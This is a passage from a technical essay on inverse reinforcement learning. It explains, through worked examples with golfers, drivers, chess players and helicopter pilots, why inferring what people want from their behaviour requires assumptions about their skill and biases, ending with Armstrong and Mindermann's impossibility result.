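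Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The program predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a fitted Boltzmann model. It inferred almost perfectly how far each agent looked ahead, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the rewards it had inferred. It was less accurate about those rewards even though the researchers had generated the behaviour with the same kind of planner that the program assumed.

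A budget also depends on motivation, not just ability. Someone who doesn't care much about getting out of a maze will think less about it, and the program would record this as a small budget. Straub and Rothkopf's tracking model had a similar difficulty because people may have stopped trying to follow a faint blob. To separate motivation from ability, an observer could raise the prize and see whether the person thinks further ahead.

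### The driver who didn't see the ice

People can also plan well and still fail because they left something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices only some of the things on the road and then drives as well as possible as if nothing else were there. Which set C of things she notices depends on a score:

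score(C) = (how well she would really do if she noticed only C) − (number of things in C) + bias(C).

The first two terms mean that she tends to notice things that matter and ignore things that don't. The bias adds or subtracts points for each thing of a given kind, so a driver from a warm region might have a negative bias for ice. The probability that she notices a particular set of things is proportional to the exponential of that set's score. The observer sees only how she drives, so the program adds up the probability of her actions over all the sets she might have noticed and looks for the biases that make those actions most likely.

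In their simplest test world, the driver earns 100 points for reaching her destination. She loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty itself, but the car slides sideways on it 40% of the time. Suppose one patch of ice has cones on both sides and another has parked cars. Ignoring the small penalty for steering round them, she loses an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points if she fails to notice the first patch and 0.4 × 200 = 80 if she fails to notice the second, since a crash also loses her the 100 points for arriving. The table shows how much noticing each patch adds to the score.

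| Bias for ice | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 80 − 1 = 79 |
| −10 | −7 | 69 |
| −100 | −97 | −21 |

A driver with no bias notices the first patch of ice 95% of the time and the second almost always. With a bias of −10, she misses the ice by the cones but sees the ice by the cars. With a bias of −100, she misses both.

Suppose an observer watches the driver whose bias is −10 and assumes that she sees everything. She drives straight over the ice between the cones, which loses her 1 point for the move and 4 for the risk of sliding, whereas going round would lose her only 2. The observer can explain this only by supposing that driving on ice is worth at least 3 points to her. Any value from there up to about 79 also fits her avoiding the ice between the parked cars. The observer has mistaken a lapse of attention for a liking for ice, and a machine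 that acted on this reward might go out of its way to drive on ice. A road with ice off to one side would reveal the mistake, because only a driver who liked ice would steer towards it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether such a false reward could account for 100 simulated trips by a driver with a bias of −10 for ice. They gave an IRL program the true rewards and let it add separate bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones. The program could also adjust how random and how short-sighted the driver was. The fit was still poor. The biased driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

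In this case an observer who compared the models could tell that something was wrong with the taste for ice. But the researchers had looked for a layout that would show the difference, so we can't infer from the result how often a false reward would go unnoticed. Steinhardt and Evans's example of the boring job shows that the wrong preference can sometimes predict better than the right one.

Their own method recovered most of the biases they tested. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave the program 125 trips by each. It estimated the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car is so damaging that almost any driver notices one, so the bias rarely changes what she does. That makes it hard to estimate, even though the consequences would be severe if it did change her behavior.

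They also used ten scenes from recordings of real traffic. A driving program controlled one car, and the researchers simulated inattention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. The program drove round the car ahead when it could detect only that car, but it drove straight towards its destination and crashed when it could detect only a car behind. The method reliably recovered biases that depended on where other vehicles were and how they were moving, using about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers.

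All the drivers were simulated, though, and the method was given their preferences. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work. Given that a driver wants to arrive safely, their method can infer that she tends to overlook ice, but it can't yet work out from her driving alone whether she overlooks ice or likes it.

### Chess, where the aim is known

Chess offers a far larger record of real human mistakes, and nearly everyone who plays a rated game is trying to win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program that tries to play the move a person would play instead of the best one. Users can set it to match players of a chosen level. Maia learned from a vast number of games on the website Lichess. Unlike ordinary chess programs, it doesn't search through future moves. The researchers also trained a system to predict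 when people would make mistakes.

The original Maia had separate versions for different player ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single model that considers both players' ratings. The new model predicted moves better than the original 1100 and 1900 versions at almost every combination of ratings. All the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, since there are usually more bad moves to choose from. But the new model's advantage was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. Human mistakes in chess are therefore far from random, and a program can learn which ones to expect at each level.

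In terms of Bayes' rule, Maia estimates the probability of a move given that the player wants to win and has a certain rating. To infer what a player wants, an observer also needs the probability of the move if the player wants something else. A father who lets his daughter win may make the same sort of moves as a weak player who is trying to win. Maia set to a low rating might predict those moves well, and an observer who relied on that fit would conclude that he is a weak player. His rating wouldn't help if he always plays like this, because ratings are calculated from results and measure skill only in people who try to win. The observer would need evidence of his skill from games he tried to win.

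Maia also predicts mistakes without explaining them. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move, and proposes a method that does. The method of Jacob and colleagues offers one kind of explanation. When they applied it to human games, assuming that all the players wanted to win, it predicted moves at least as well as a Boltzmann model, and the budgets it inferred correlated with the players' skill. A model of this kind could suggest what would help a player, such as more time, whereas Maia can only predict what the player is likely to do without that help.

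### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a person's way of acting stays the same while the observer watches. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, consider a person who is still learning what two buttons do. One usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. In the extreme case where each button gives either fruit half the time, a person who knows this has no reason to choose one button over the other, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A learner who doesn't know it may press a button again after getting the fruit she prefers and switch after getting the other. If she does this nine times out of ten, a single switch after a banana is nine times as likely if she prefers apples than if she prefers bananas. But when the buttons are reliable, a person who already understands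 them reveals more than a learner does.

Learning could also distinguish the golfer who wants the green but overrates her skill from the one who wants the pond and knows her skill. As before, both start by hitting over the pond 88% of the time. Suppose the first golfer learns from her results, and her initial belief carries as much weight as five shots, four of them successful. After ten more shots over the pond, two of which clear it, she estimates her chance of clearing it at 6/15, or 40%, and hits over it only half the time. After fifty such shots, she does so about a third of the time. The golfer who wants the pond already knows her skill, so she keeps hitting over it 88% of the time.

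Giles and Chan found a similar effect in simulations. They designed a small problem in which a Boltzmann-rational person would reveal nothing about her reward. An observer who watched a learner make 500 attempts at it became practically certain of the right reward. They also tried a grid of 25 squares with 25 possible rewards. There, the learner was sometimes more informative than the Boltzmann-rational person when β was 2, which made choices fairly random, but less informative when β was 10.

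The observer has to know whether the person is still learning or has settled behaviour. When the observer got this wrong, in either direction, the probability she gave to the true reward after 181 attempts was barely above the 4% expected from a blind guess among 25 rewards. The inferences were worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. Knowing that the person was learning was usually enough, even if the observer was wrong about the details of how the person learned.

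An observer could therefore still go wrong about the golfer by expecting her to learn more than she does. If she wants the green but keeps believing that she can clear the pond, an observer who expects her to learn from every splash will take her persistence as evidence that she wants the water. Giles and Chan's learners also always favour whatever seems best to them at the time and never do something just for practice. An observer who relied on their model would misread the violin pupil who repeats a bar she detests.

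## Can several imperfect demonstrations reveal a result that none of them reached?

An observer can sometimes compare several attempts at the same thing and infer a goal that none of them reached. If five darts are scattered around a bare patch of wall, we guess that the thrower was aiming at the patch. That guess is only good if the darts missed in different directions. If they all missed in the same direction, the observer needs someone to rate the attempts.

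### One intended flight behind several flawed ones

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, used this idea to teach aerobatics to a radio-controlled helicopter. It is hard to specify a flip by hand, because the path has to look like a flip and be physically possible for the helicopter to follow. An expert pilot can demonstrate a flip, but he drifts, and each attempt is different. Coates and colleagues therefore treated each flight as a noisy copy of a single path that the pilot intended but never flew exactly.

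Averaging the flights second by second would not recover that path. The pilot is faster on some attempts than on others, so at a given moment one helicopter may be upside down while another is upright, and their average is a helicopter on its side. The program assumes instead that

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + noise.

The state includes the helicopter's position and movement and the pilot's controls. The drift is a slow wandering in position during one flight, and the noise includes measurement errors and the pilot's slips. Drift and noise both average zero. Each state on the intended path must also roughly follow from the one before, according to an approximate model of how the helicopter flies plus a correction estimated from the flights.

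The program has to estimate both the intended path and which moments match. Either would be fairly easy to find given the other, so it alternates between them. With the matching fixed, it estimates the path using a Kalman smoother, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements taken before and after it, and updates its estimates of how large each kind of error is. With the path fixed, it stretches or squeezes each flight in time to fit the path as closely as possible, a technique also used in speech recognition to line up recordings.

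The researchers could also give the program advice. They told it that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips and in one plane during vertical loops. They didn't tell it that loops should be round, but the loops it inferred were rounder and more alike than those the pilot flew.

A controller then flew the helicopter along the inferred paths. The helicopter performed the first autonomous loops and "tic-tocs", in which it swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground, and flew a whole airshow. During rolls on the spot, the standard deviation of its position was about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres in the group's earlier work, which had used a path written by hand. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report in a longer account, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, that the pilot agreed the controller flew better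 than he had in his demonstrations.

The pilot's agreement is better evidence than is available for most methods in this field, but the result depended partly on human judgment as well as the inference. He usually flew about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, and the researchers gave the program only the best five or so, having already judged which attempts came closer to the aim.

The method also depends on errors cancelling out. Suppose the pilot wants the top of his loop to be at 30 metres, and five flights reach 28, 31, 29, 33 and 29. The average is 30, though no flight peaked at exactly that height. If he misjudges height from the ground and flies each loop 3 metres lower, the flights reach 25, 28, 26, 30 and 26, and the average is 27. The program does more than take averages, but it assumes that errors average zero, so it would also treat the missing 3 metres as part of what he intended.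 With more flights, the estimate would settle more firmly on the wrong height. The same would happen with several pilots if they had all learned the same bad habit. Advice about the right height would correct the mistake, but that part of the aim would then be supplied by a person rather than inferred from the flights.

### Which attempts failed?

A simple way to add information is to label each attempt as a success or a failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) credits *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) with showing that learning from both successes and failures can reduce ambiguity about the reward.

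The golfer example shows why labeling failures helps. Suppose she plays 50 rounds and hits over the pond in 45 of them, reaching the green 9 times and landing in the pond 36 times. In the other 5 rounds, she hits to the fairway. Maximum-entropy IRL inferred that she valued the pond most, because her ball landed there so often. If someone marks every ball in the pond as a failure, an observer can raise the weight of whatever is more common among the successes and lower the weight of whatever is more common among the failures, which immediately gives the pond a negative weight.

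But labels don't show how one success compares with another. In these rounds, the observer would rank the green above the fairway only because the golfer reached the green more often. If she had hit over the pond in 30 rounds, she would have reached the green 6 times and the fairway 20 times, and the same rule would rank the fairway first.

Learning from labels is harder when every attempt fails. If someone carries coffee to a table and spills it every time, an observer who treats everything in a failed attempt as unwanted will conclude that she didn't want to reach the table either. A successful attempt would also end at the table, which would show that the spilling was the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) lists the method of Shiarlis and colleagues among those that need some expert demonstrations, so that method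 doesn't directly help with a result that nobody reached.

### Which attempts were better?

A ranking can help even if every attempt fell short, because it shows which changes were improvements. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, T-REX, in 2019. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method gives each attempt a total reward R and assumes that

P(attempt 2 ranks above attempt 1) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

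This method applies the Boltzmann formula to whole attempts. The program searches for the reward function that makes the observed ranking most probable, and a machine then plans to maximize that reward. If some behavior would earn a higher reward than the best attempt, the machine can do better than any of the demonstrators.

Suppose a child pours three cups of tea that are 20%, 40% and 60% full, and a parent ranks the fuller cups higher. A reward that rises with the amount of tea explains the ranking, and a machine that follows it will fill the cup, which is better than any of the child's attempts. But if the reward counts millilitres, the machine will keep pouring after the cup is full. None of the attempts overflowed, so the ranking fits both a wish for a full cup and a wish for as much tea as possible. To tell them apart, the observer needs either an attempt that overflowed or a reason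 to expect that the reward levels off.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published soon afterwards, needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds different amounts of random behaviour to it, and ranks the more random attempts lower. This is reasonable if the demonstrator does better than chance, but our golfer does worse. By her own values (1 for the green, 0.4 for the fairway, 0 for the pond), her usual rounds are worth 0.22 on average, and they would be worth 0.30 if she chose her shots by tossing a coin. Adding random behaviour therefore improves her policy, and the automatic ranking is backwards. Since her usual rounds end in the pond much more often than the random ones, a program that uses this ranking will again infer that she likes the pond.

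Ranking her rounds by where the ball ended up would avoid this mistake, but whoever ranked them would have to know what golfers want. People also can't always put attempts in order. Kim and colleagues point out that ranking doesn't work for demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different things.

### How skilled is each person?

Other researchers try to estimate skill from the demonstrations themselves. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define a person's expertise by how well their choices serve their own aims. They argue that a robot that estimates this expertise could also infer aims the person fails to demonstrate properly.

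Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' robot has a model of how the environment works and a list of features that might matter. It assigns probabilities to combinations of feature weights and inverse temperature β, and updates them with Bayes' rule after each demonstration. In one version it chooses from a fixed list of combinations, which is quick but can go wrong if none of them fits the person. In another it searches a continuous range for the best fit. They report that in simulations the joint method's error measures were on average about a hundredth of those from inference that started with wrong assumptions about preferences and expertise.

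Fitting β still doesn't help with our golfer's lasting error, because a single number for expertise can only represent how consistently someone chooses. The hypothesis that she wants the pond, with a β of about 5.5, exactly predicts that nine in ten of her shots land there. The robot would conclude that she is aiming for the pond and is fairly good at hitting it.

Beliaev and Pedarsani allow for lasting errors as well as inconsistent ones. Their method, IRLEED, gives each person a precision, which works like β, and a bias:

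reward as person i perceives it = shared true reward + bias of person i.

The program compares how often each feature occurs in a person's demonstrations with how often the model predicts it. It adjusts that person's bias to close the difference, and adjusts the shared reward by the sum of everybody's corrections, giving more weight to more precise people. If the model's predicted behavior scores higher than the person's demonstrations on the reward that person perceives, the program lowers that person's precision.

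Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward is one of the best-fitting answers, but note that it isn't the only one. If biases are unrestricted, every possible shared reward fits the data equally well. For example, if the program adds 1 to the shared value of the pond and subtracts 1 from everybody's bias towards ponds, everybody's perceived reward and predicted behaviour stay the same.

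Something other than the fit has to decide between them. A natural choice is to prefer small biases, which puts the shared reward near the average of what the individuals seem to want. This is sensible if people's biases differ and roughly cancel, as the helicopter pilot's errors did. But suppose every member of the golf club overrates her shots as badly as our golfer does. An observer who assumes the members know their odds will infer that each of them values the green at more than ten times the fairway. The average of these inferred values is the same, so the program finds no bias in anyone.

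### What if the observer knows how far short people fall?

In the following example, the observer knows each person's shortfall in advance. Three options, A, B and C, have rewards that are never negative and add up to 1. Ann always picks B and falls exactly 0.3 short of the best option. Ben always picks C and falls exactly 0.5 short. Neither of them picked the best option, so it must be A. If A is worth M, then

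M + (M − 0.3) + (M − 0.5) = 1,

which gives M = 0.6. The rewards are therefore 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The observer has worked out that A is the best option, and by how much, though nobody chose it.

This depends on knowing the exact shortfalls. If we know only that Ann falls at most 0.3 short and Ben at most 0.5, other rewards fit too. All three rewards could be equal, in which case nobody falls short, or they could be 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The value of A could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

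Kim and colleagues use upper limits of this kind in problems with many steps. For each demonstrator k, the observer declares a number ε_k, the most by which that person falls short of the best possible policy. A candidate reward function r stays in the running only if, for every possible policy,

(reward of that policy under r) − (reward of demonstrator k under r) ≤ ε_k.

Each side of this condition is a weighted sum of the numbers in r. The weights come from how often a policy leads to each situation and action, with later steps counting for less, so every condition is linear in r. There are too many policies to check one at a time. Adding an unknown for each situation, an upper limit on the reward any policy could earn from there, lets a standard linear program handle all the conditions together. The feasible reward set consists of the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's conditions.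 As in the example, rewards are never negative and add up to 1.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set of rewards. The set shrinks if, under some remaining reward, the newcomer performs worse than their declared limit allows. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees the set shrinks. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations of situation and action, and a newcomer spends 20% of the time on new ones, the set shrinks whenever the newcomer's limit is below 0.2/50 = 0.004.

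#### When the right reward can be found

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by a gap, the largest regret that the truly best policy would have under any reward still in the set. If the gap is zero, this policy is best under every remaining reward, though other policies may tie with it under some of them. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward.

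One theorem covers demonstrators who come close to the best behaviour, alone or in combination:

gap ≤ smallest value of (difference from the best behaviour + declared limit).

The observer may use the smallest value of the bound over all mixtures of the demonstrators. For instance, if someone picks the better of two options 99% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.01, the difference is 0.02 and the gap is at most 0.03. The bound is useless for Ann and Ben because no mixture of B and C resembles A.

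The other theorem doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a wrong reward, under which the truly best policy has a regret greater than some small number δ. To exclude it, the observer needs a demonstrator k and a comparison reward under which the truly best policy really is best. Under the comparison reward, k must fall short by almost the full declared amount, at least ε_k − δ. Moving from the comparison reward to the wrong one must also increase the best policy's lead over k. Then k's regret under the wrong reward is

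(best policy's regret) + (increase in its lead over k) + (k's regret under the comparison reward),

and this is more than δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k. The wrong reward makes k worse than the declared limit allows, so it drops out. If the observer can do this for every such wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues show that under a slightly stricter condition a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

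So limits have to be tight as well as true, and the people they apply to have to cover enough of the task between them. A reward that Kim and colleagues construct in one of their proofs shows how much is enough. It gives the same amount to every action that anybody took in a given situation, and nothing to any other action. Every demonstrator is perfect under this reward, so even the strictest limit can't exclude it. But if the truly best policy includes an action that nobody took, that policy isn't the best under this reward, and the gap can't be zero. With upper limits alone, several people can therefore reveal a complete performance that none of them gave, provided that each part of it appears in somebody's demonstration. Knowing the exact shortfalls can reveal more, as it did with Ann and Ben.

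#### How other estimators can go wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that, on data that make their own bound arbitrarily small, a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method can each still be wrong by a fixed amount. The maximum-entropy example has two options, one person who nearly always picks the better one, and many who always pick the worse one. The method adds up everyone's evidence, so the poor demonstrators can outweigh the good one even though it treats them as unreliable. With β = 10 for the good demonstrator and β = 1 for the others, 27 poor demonstrators are enough to put the worse option at least 0.5 ahead. They don't affect the feasible set, because a person who may be as much as 1 short of the best rules nothing out.

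The ranking example has three options, of which the first is best. In two comparisons, someone who almost always picks the second option is ranked above someone who picks the third. In another, someone who picks the first option is also ranked above the person who picks the third. These rankings are all correct, but nobody compares the first option with the second, and the method gives the entire reward to the second.

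These examples show how the other methods can fail, but not that they usually do. The comparisons are also slightly uneven. In the ranking example, the feasible-set method is also given the information that the person who picks the first option is perfect, which almost determines the answer. In the maximum-entropy example, Kim and colleagues fix β for each person in advance, whereas IRLEED estimates precision from the data.

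#### Twenty portals and five tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated travellers in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each lead from one square to another. A traveller who doesn't know about a portal ignores it and otherwise takes the best route. In one test, the first traveller knew one portal, the next knew two, and so on up to twenty. In the other test, each traveller knew a single, different portal. The table shows the regret of the truly best policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower regret is better.

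| Travellers | Method | With 1 traveller | With 20 travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first test, the twentieth traveller knew every portal, so a good result isn't surprising. The second test directly checks whether people can reveal a result that none of them reached, because no traveller knew more than one portal. The feasible-set method combined their knowledge almost completely. Maximum entropy barely improved, probably because 19 of the 20 travellers ignored any given portal.

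Even a reward that assigned everything the same value would score a perfect zero on this measure, because it would make every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the feasible set that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline policy they know or assume to be much worse.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then tested whether the trained model scored a correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than guessing. But the feasible-set method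 used a baseline answer that had "unknown" at every step, which in effect marked "unknown" as bad and may account for part of the method's advantage.

#### Skill as an input

In both experiments, Kim and colleagues set the declared limit to 0.1 for every demonstrator. They acknowledge that the limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with high ones and gradually lowering them while monitoring the results. Lowering a limit too far excludes the true reward from the set, as happens if the observer declares that Ann falls at most 0.2 short when she really falls 0.3 short. The observer can't detect this mistake from the data, because three equal rewards satisfy any limits and so the set is never empty.

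The method therefore uses a person's skill to infer their preferences, but somebody has to specify how skilled they are. This is hard to do without already knowing a good deal about what they want. A golf handicap roughly measures how many strokes a player loses through lack of skill, but only because the rules define the score and we assume she is trying to keep hers low.

The rule for choosing one reward from the set makes another assumption about skill, that the demonstrators do better than some baseline. Kim and colleagues suggest random choice as the baseline when there is no natural one. But choosing at random would earn 0.33, more than the 0.2 that Ann and Ben earn on average. If the observer uses this baseline anyway, with the upper limits of 0.3 and 0.5, the rule selects a reward under which A is worth nothing. Always picking C is worse than Ann and Ben's average, but with that as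 the baseline, A can at best tie with B.

### Doing better than someone and knowing what they wanted

A machine can outperform its demonstrators while being wrong about their preferences. Suppose it values B at 0.75, C at 0.25 and A at 0, although Ann and Ben would both like A best. It will always pick B and earn 0.3, which is more than their average of 0.2. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that the theory behind T-REX and D-REX gives a condition for outperforming the demonstrations but doesn't guarantee that the method recovers the rewards under which the best policy is optimal.

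A system's designers can also know what someone wants and be unable to do it. The helicopter researchers knew what a tic-toc should look like before they used demonstrations, but they repeatedly failed to fly one from a path they had written by hand. Abbeel and colleagues later extended their method so that the helicopter could perform "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot. This went far beyond the demonstrations, but it isn't evidence of what the pilot wanted when he flew them, since he was trying to do flips.

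Even the inferred loops only partly reveal the pilot's preferences. The program estimated the path he was trying to fly, and the researchers wrote a reward function that penalized the helicopter for straying from it. If a gust forced him to choose between a rounder loop and a higher one, that path wouldn't show which he would prefer.

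## Can behaviour alone ever separate preference from skill?

Every method so far has needed some fact about the demonstrator's shortcomings that her behaviour didn't supply, such as a task with a known goal, a short list of possible biases, or a limit on how far she falls short of optimal behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that neither more data nor a cleverer method can make such facts unnecessary.

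The setup assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and what the demonstrator's entire policy is, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

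This ambiguity is worse than the others in IRL. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so nobody needs to know the scale. Some pairs of rewards lead to the same best behaviour in one environment but not in another, and an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfect agent in enough environments. But if the agent may be imperfect in any way, more environments don't help, because the policy in the theorem already specifies what the agent does in every situation.

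Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs of planner and reward that explain any policy perfectly. To illustrate them, suppose the golfer also plays a second hole, where her ball lies beside the pond and she can tap it into the water or onto the fairway with no risk of missing. Assume for now that she always hits over the pond at the first hole and always taps the ball onto the fairway at the second.

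| What she wants | How she chooses | Regret per shot | What a machine would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habit | 0 | Anything |
| Exactly what she does (1 for each shot she plays, 0 for any other) | Always takes the best action | 0 | Copy her |
| The opposite (−1 for each shot she plays, 0 for any other) | Always takes the worst action | 1 | Go around at the first hole and tap the ball into the pond at the second |

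She plays the same shots in all three rows, but she is perfectly skilled in the second and as unskilled as anyone could be in the third. We can't exclude these pairs by testing them on new behaviour, since each contains the whole policy and so predicts every shot. But nobody could use them to make a prediction, because writing them down requires already knowing what she will do.

A machine that picks the wrong pair may do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann take the measure of it from a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about machines with a corrupted reward signal. Let every reward lie between −1 and 1. Then, whatever policy the machine follows,

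its largest regret under any reward ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward).

The reason is that a policy can't do well under a reward and also under its opposite. Let D be the largest regret possible, and suppose that policy π′ suffers it under reward R. Write V for the value of a policy under R, and V* for the best value. Under −R, the best policy earns at least −V(π′), so the machine's two regrets satisfy

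regret under R + regret under −R ≥ (V* − V(π)) + (V(π) − V(π′)) = D.

One of the two must therefore be at least D/2. With two options, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no machine can guarantee a lower one without assumptions about the planner. This bound is for the worst-case reward, not a likely one. Most of us would dismiss the third row of the table at once, but given the theorem, we need to justify doing so.

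### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and they prefer the simpler one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post by one of the two researchers, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity says it should move. No observation could count against the angels, but this doesn't matter, because a physicist who believed in them would make the same predictions as everyone else. The choice does matter when the theories are about preferences, because two accounts of the golfer may agree about every shot she will play and still lead a machine to do opposite things, depending on which account it acts on.

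Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the policy also produces it, through the short step of applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For the second, it gives 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to the rest, and adds the instruction to take the action with the highest reward.
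3. Each of the three is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

A similar argument applies to the true pair of planner and reward. If every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its reward, the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. An observer who had found the golfer's real preferences would therefore find their exact opposite about equally simple.

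These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the steps above never add more than a modest number of bits, c, to a program. The results follow almost immediately from that definition, so the argument is persuasive mainly because ordinary languages meet the condition. In an ordinary language, for example, finding the highest of several numbers takes only a loop and a comparison.

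The size of c also matters. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a pair's chance of being right, so a 20-bit difference makes one pair about a million times more probable than the other. A reviewer of the submitted version, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), raised a similar objection to a constant in the original proof and asked for an upper limit on it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that simplicity can identify the true pair. Nobody has given a reason to think that the difference in bits would favour that pair, and the instruction "take the lowest" is at least as short as "take the highest". The same reviewer thought that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

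Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of someone is more complex than the three in the table. They can't prove it, because they would first have to define "reasonable", and a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They point out how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. But the policy contains that detail too, so it makes every pair longer. Their better argument is that people have to decide questions that the policy doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable account is also close to the minimum complexity,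 and simplicity still can't distinguish it from the others.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent agent as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could meet that requirement by using the first explanation in half of all situations and the second in the other half, dividing the complexity between planner and reward as needed.

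### What the second hole adds

Play on the first hole fits a golfer who wants the green and overrates her shots as well as it fits one who wants the pond and knows her odds. The second hole lets us tell them apart because a golfer's opinion of her long shots makes no difference there. With β = 5 and the same values as before, the probabilities of a tap onto the fairway are as follows.

| Golfer | Pond | Fairway | P(fairway) |
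|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the green, overrates her shots | 0 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Wants the pond, knows her odds | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Perverse, with the first golfer's rewards reversed | 0 | −0.4 | 0.88 |

If she acts sensibly on her beliefs, refusing once to tap the ball into the water favours the hypothesis that she wants it on the green by about 19 to 1, and refusing twice favours it by about 350 to 1. This is much stronger evidence than any number of rounds at the first hole could provide.

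The third golfer likes the pond best and the green least, shares the first golfer's false belief, and is exponentially more likely to take whichever action seems worse. She taps the ball onto the fairway, and hits over the pond at the first hole, just as often as the first golfer. An observer who starts out thinking that golfers like her are a thousand times rarer than golfers like the first will still think so after watching her for a lifetime. The second hole can separate golfers who want the green from golfers who want the pond only if they are roughly rational, and it can't show whether she is.

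The problem with perverse golfers also arises with ordinary mistakes. A reader who commented on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines someone who drinks a lot of coffee. A machine might infer that she doesn't really want it and drinks it only because she can't wake up otherwise, which is plausible. But a machine might also infer that people would want heroin once they had tried it, and that their failure to try it is a mistake. Each theory can fit the behaviour if one is free to say which parts of it are errors.

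Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the person instead. In their example, Alice is playing poker and holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house that only two particular tens could beat. Her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has inferred from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has inferred from his manner that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see whether the decision procedure in her head used the cards or Bob's manner, we would know which she was after. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

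### How do people manage it?

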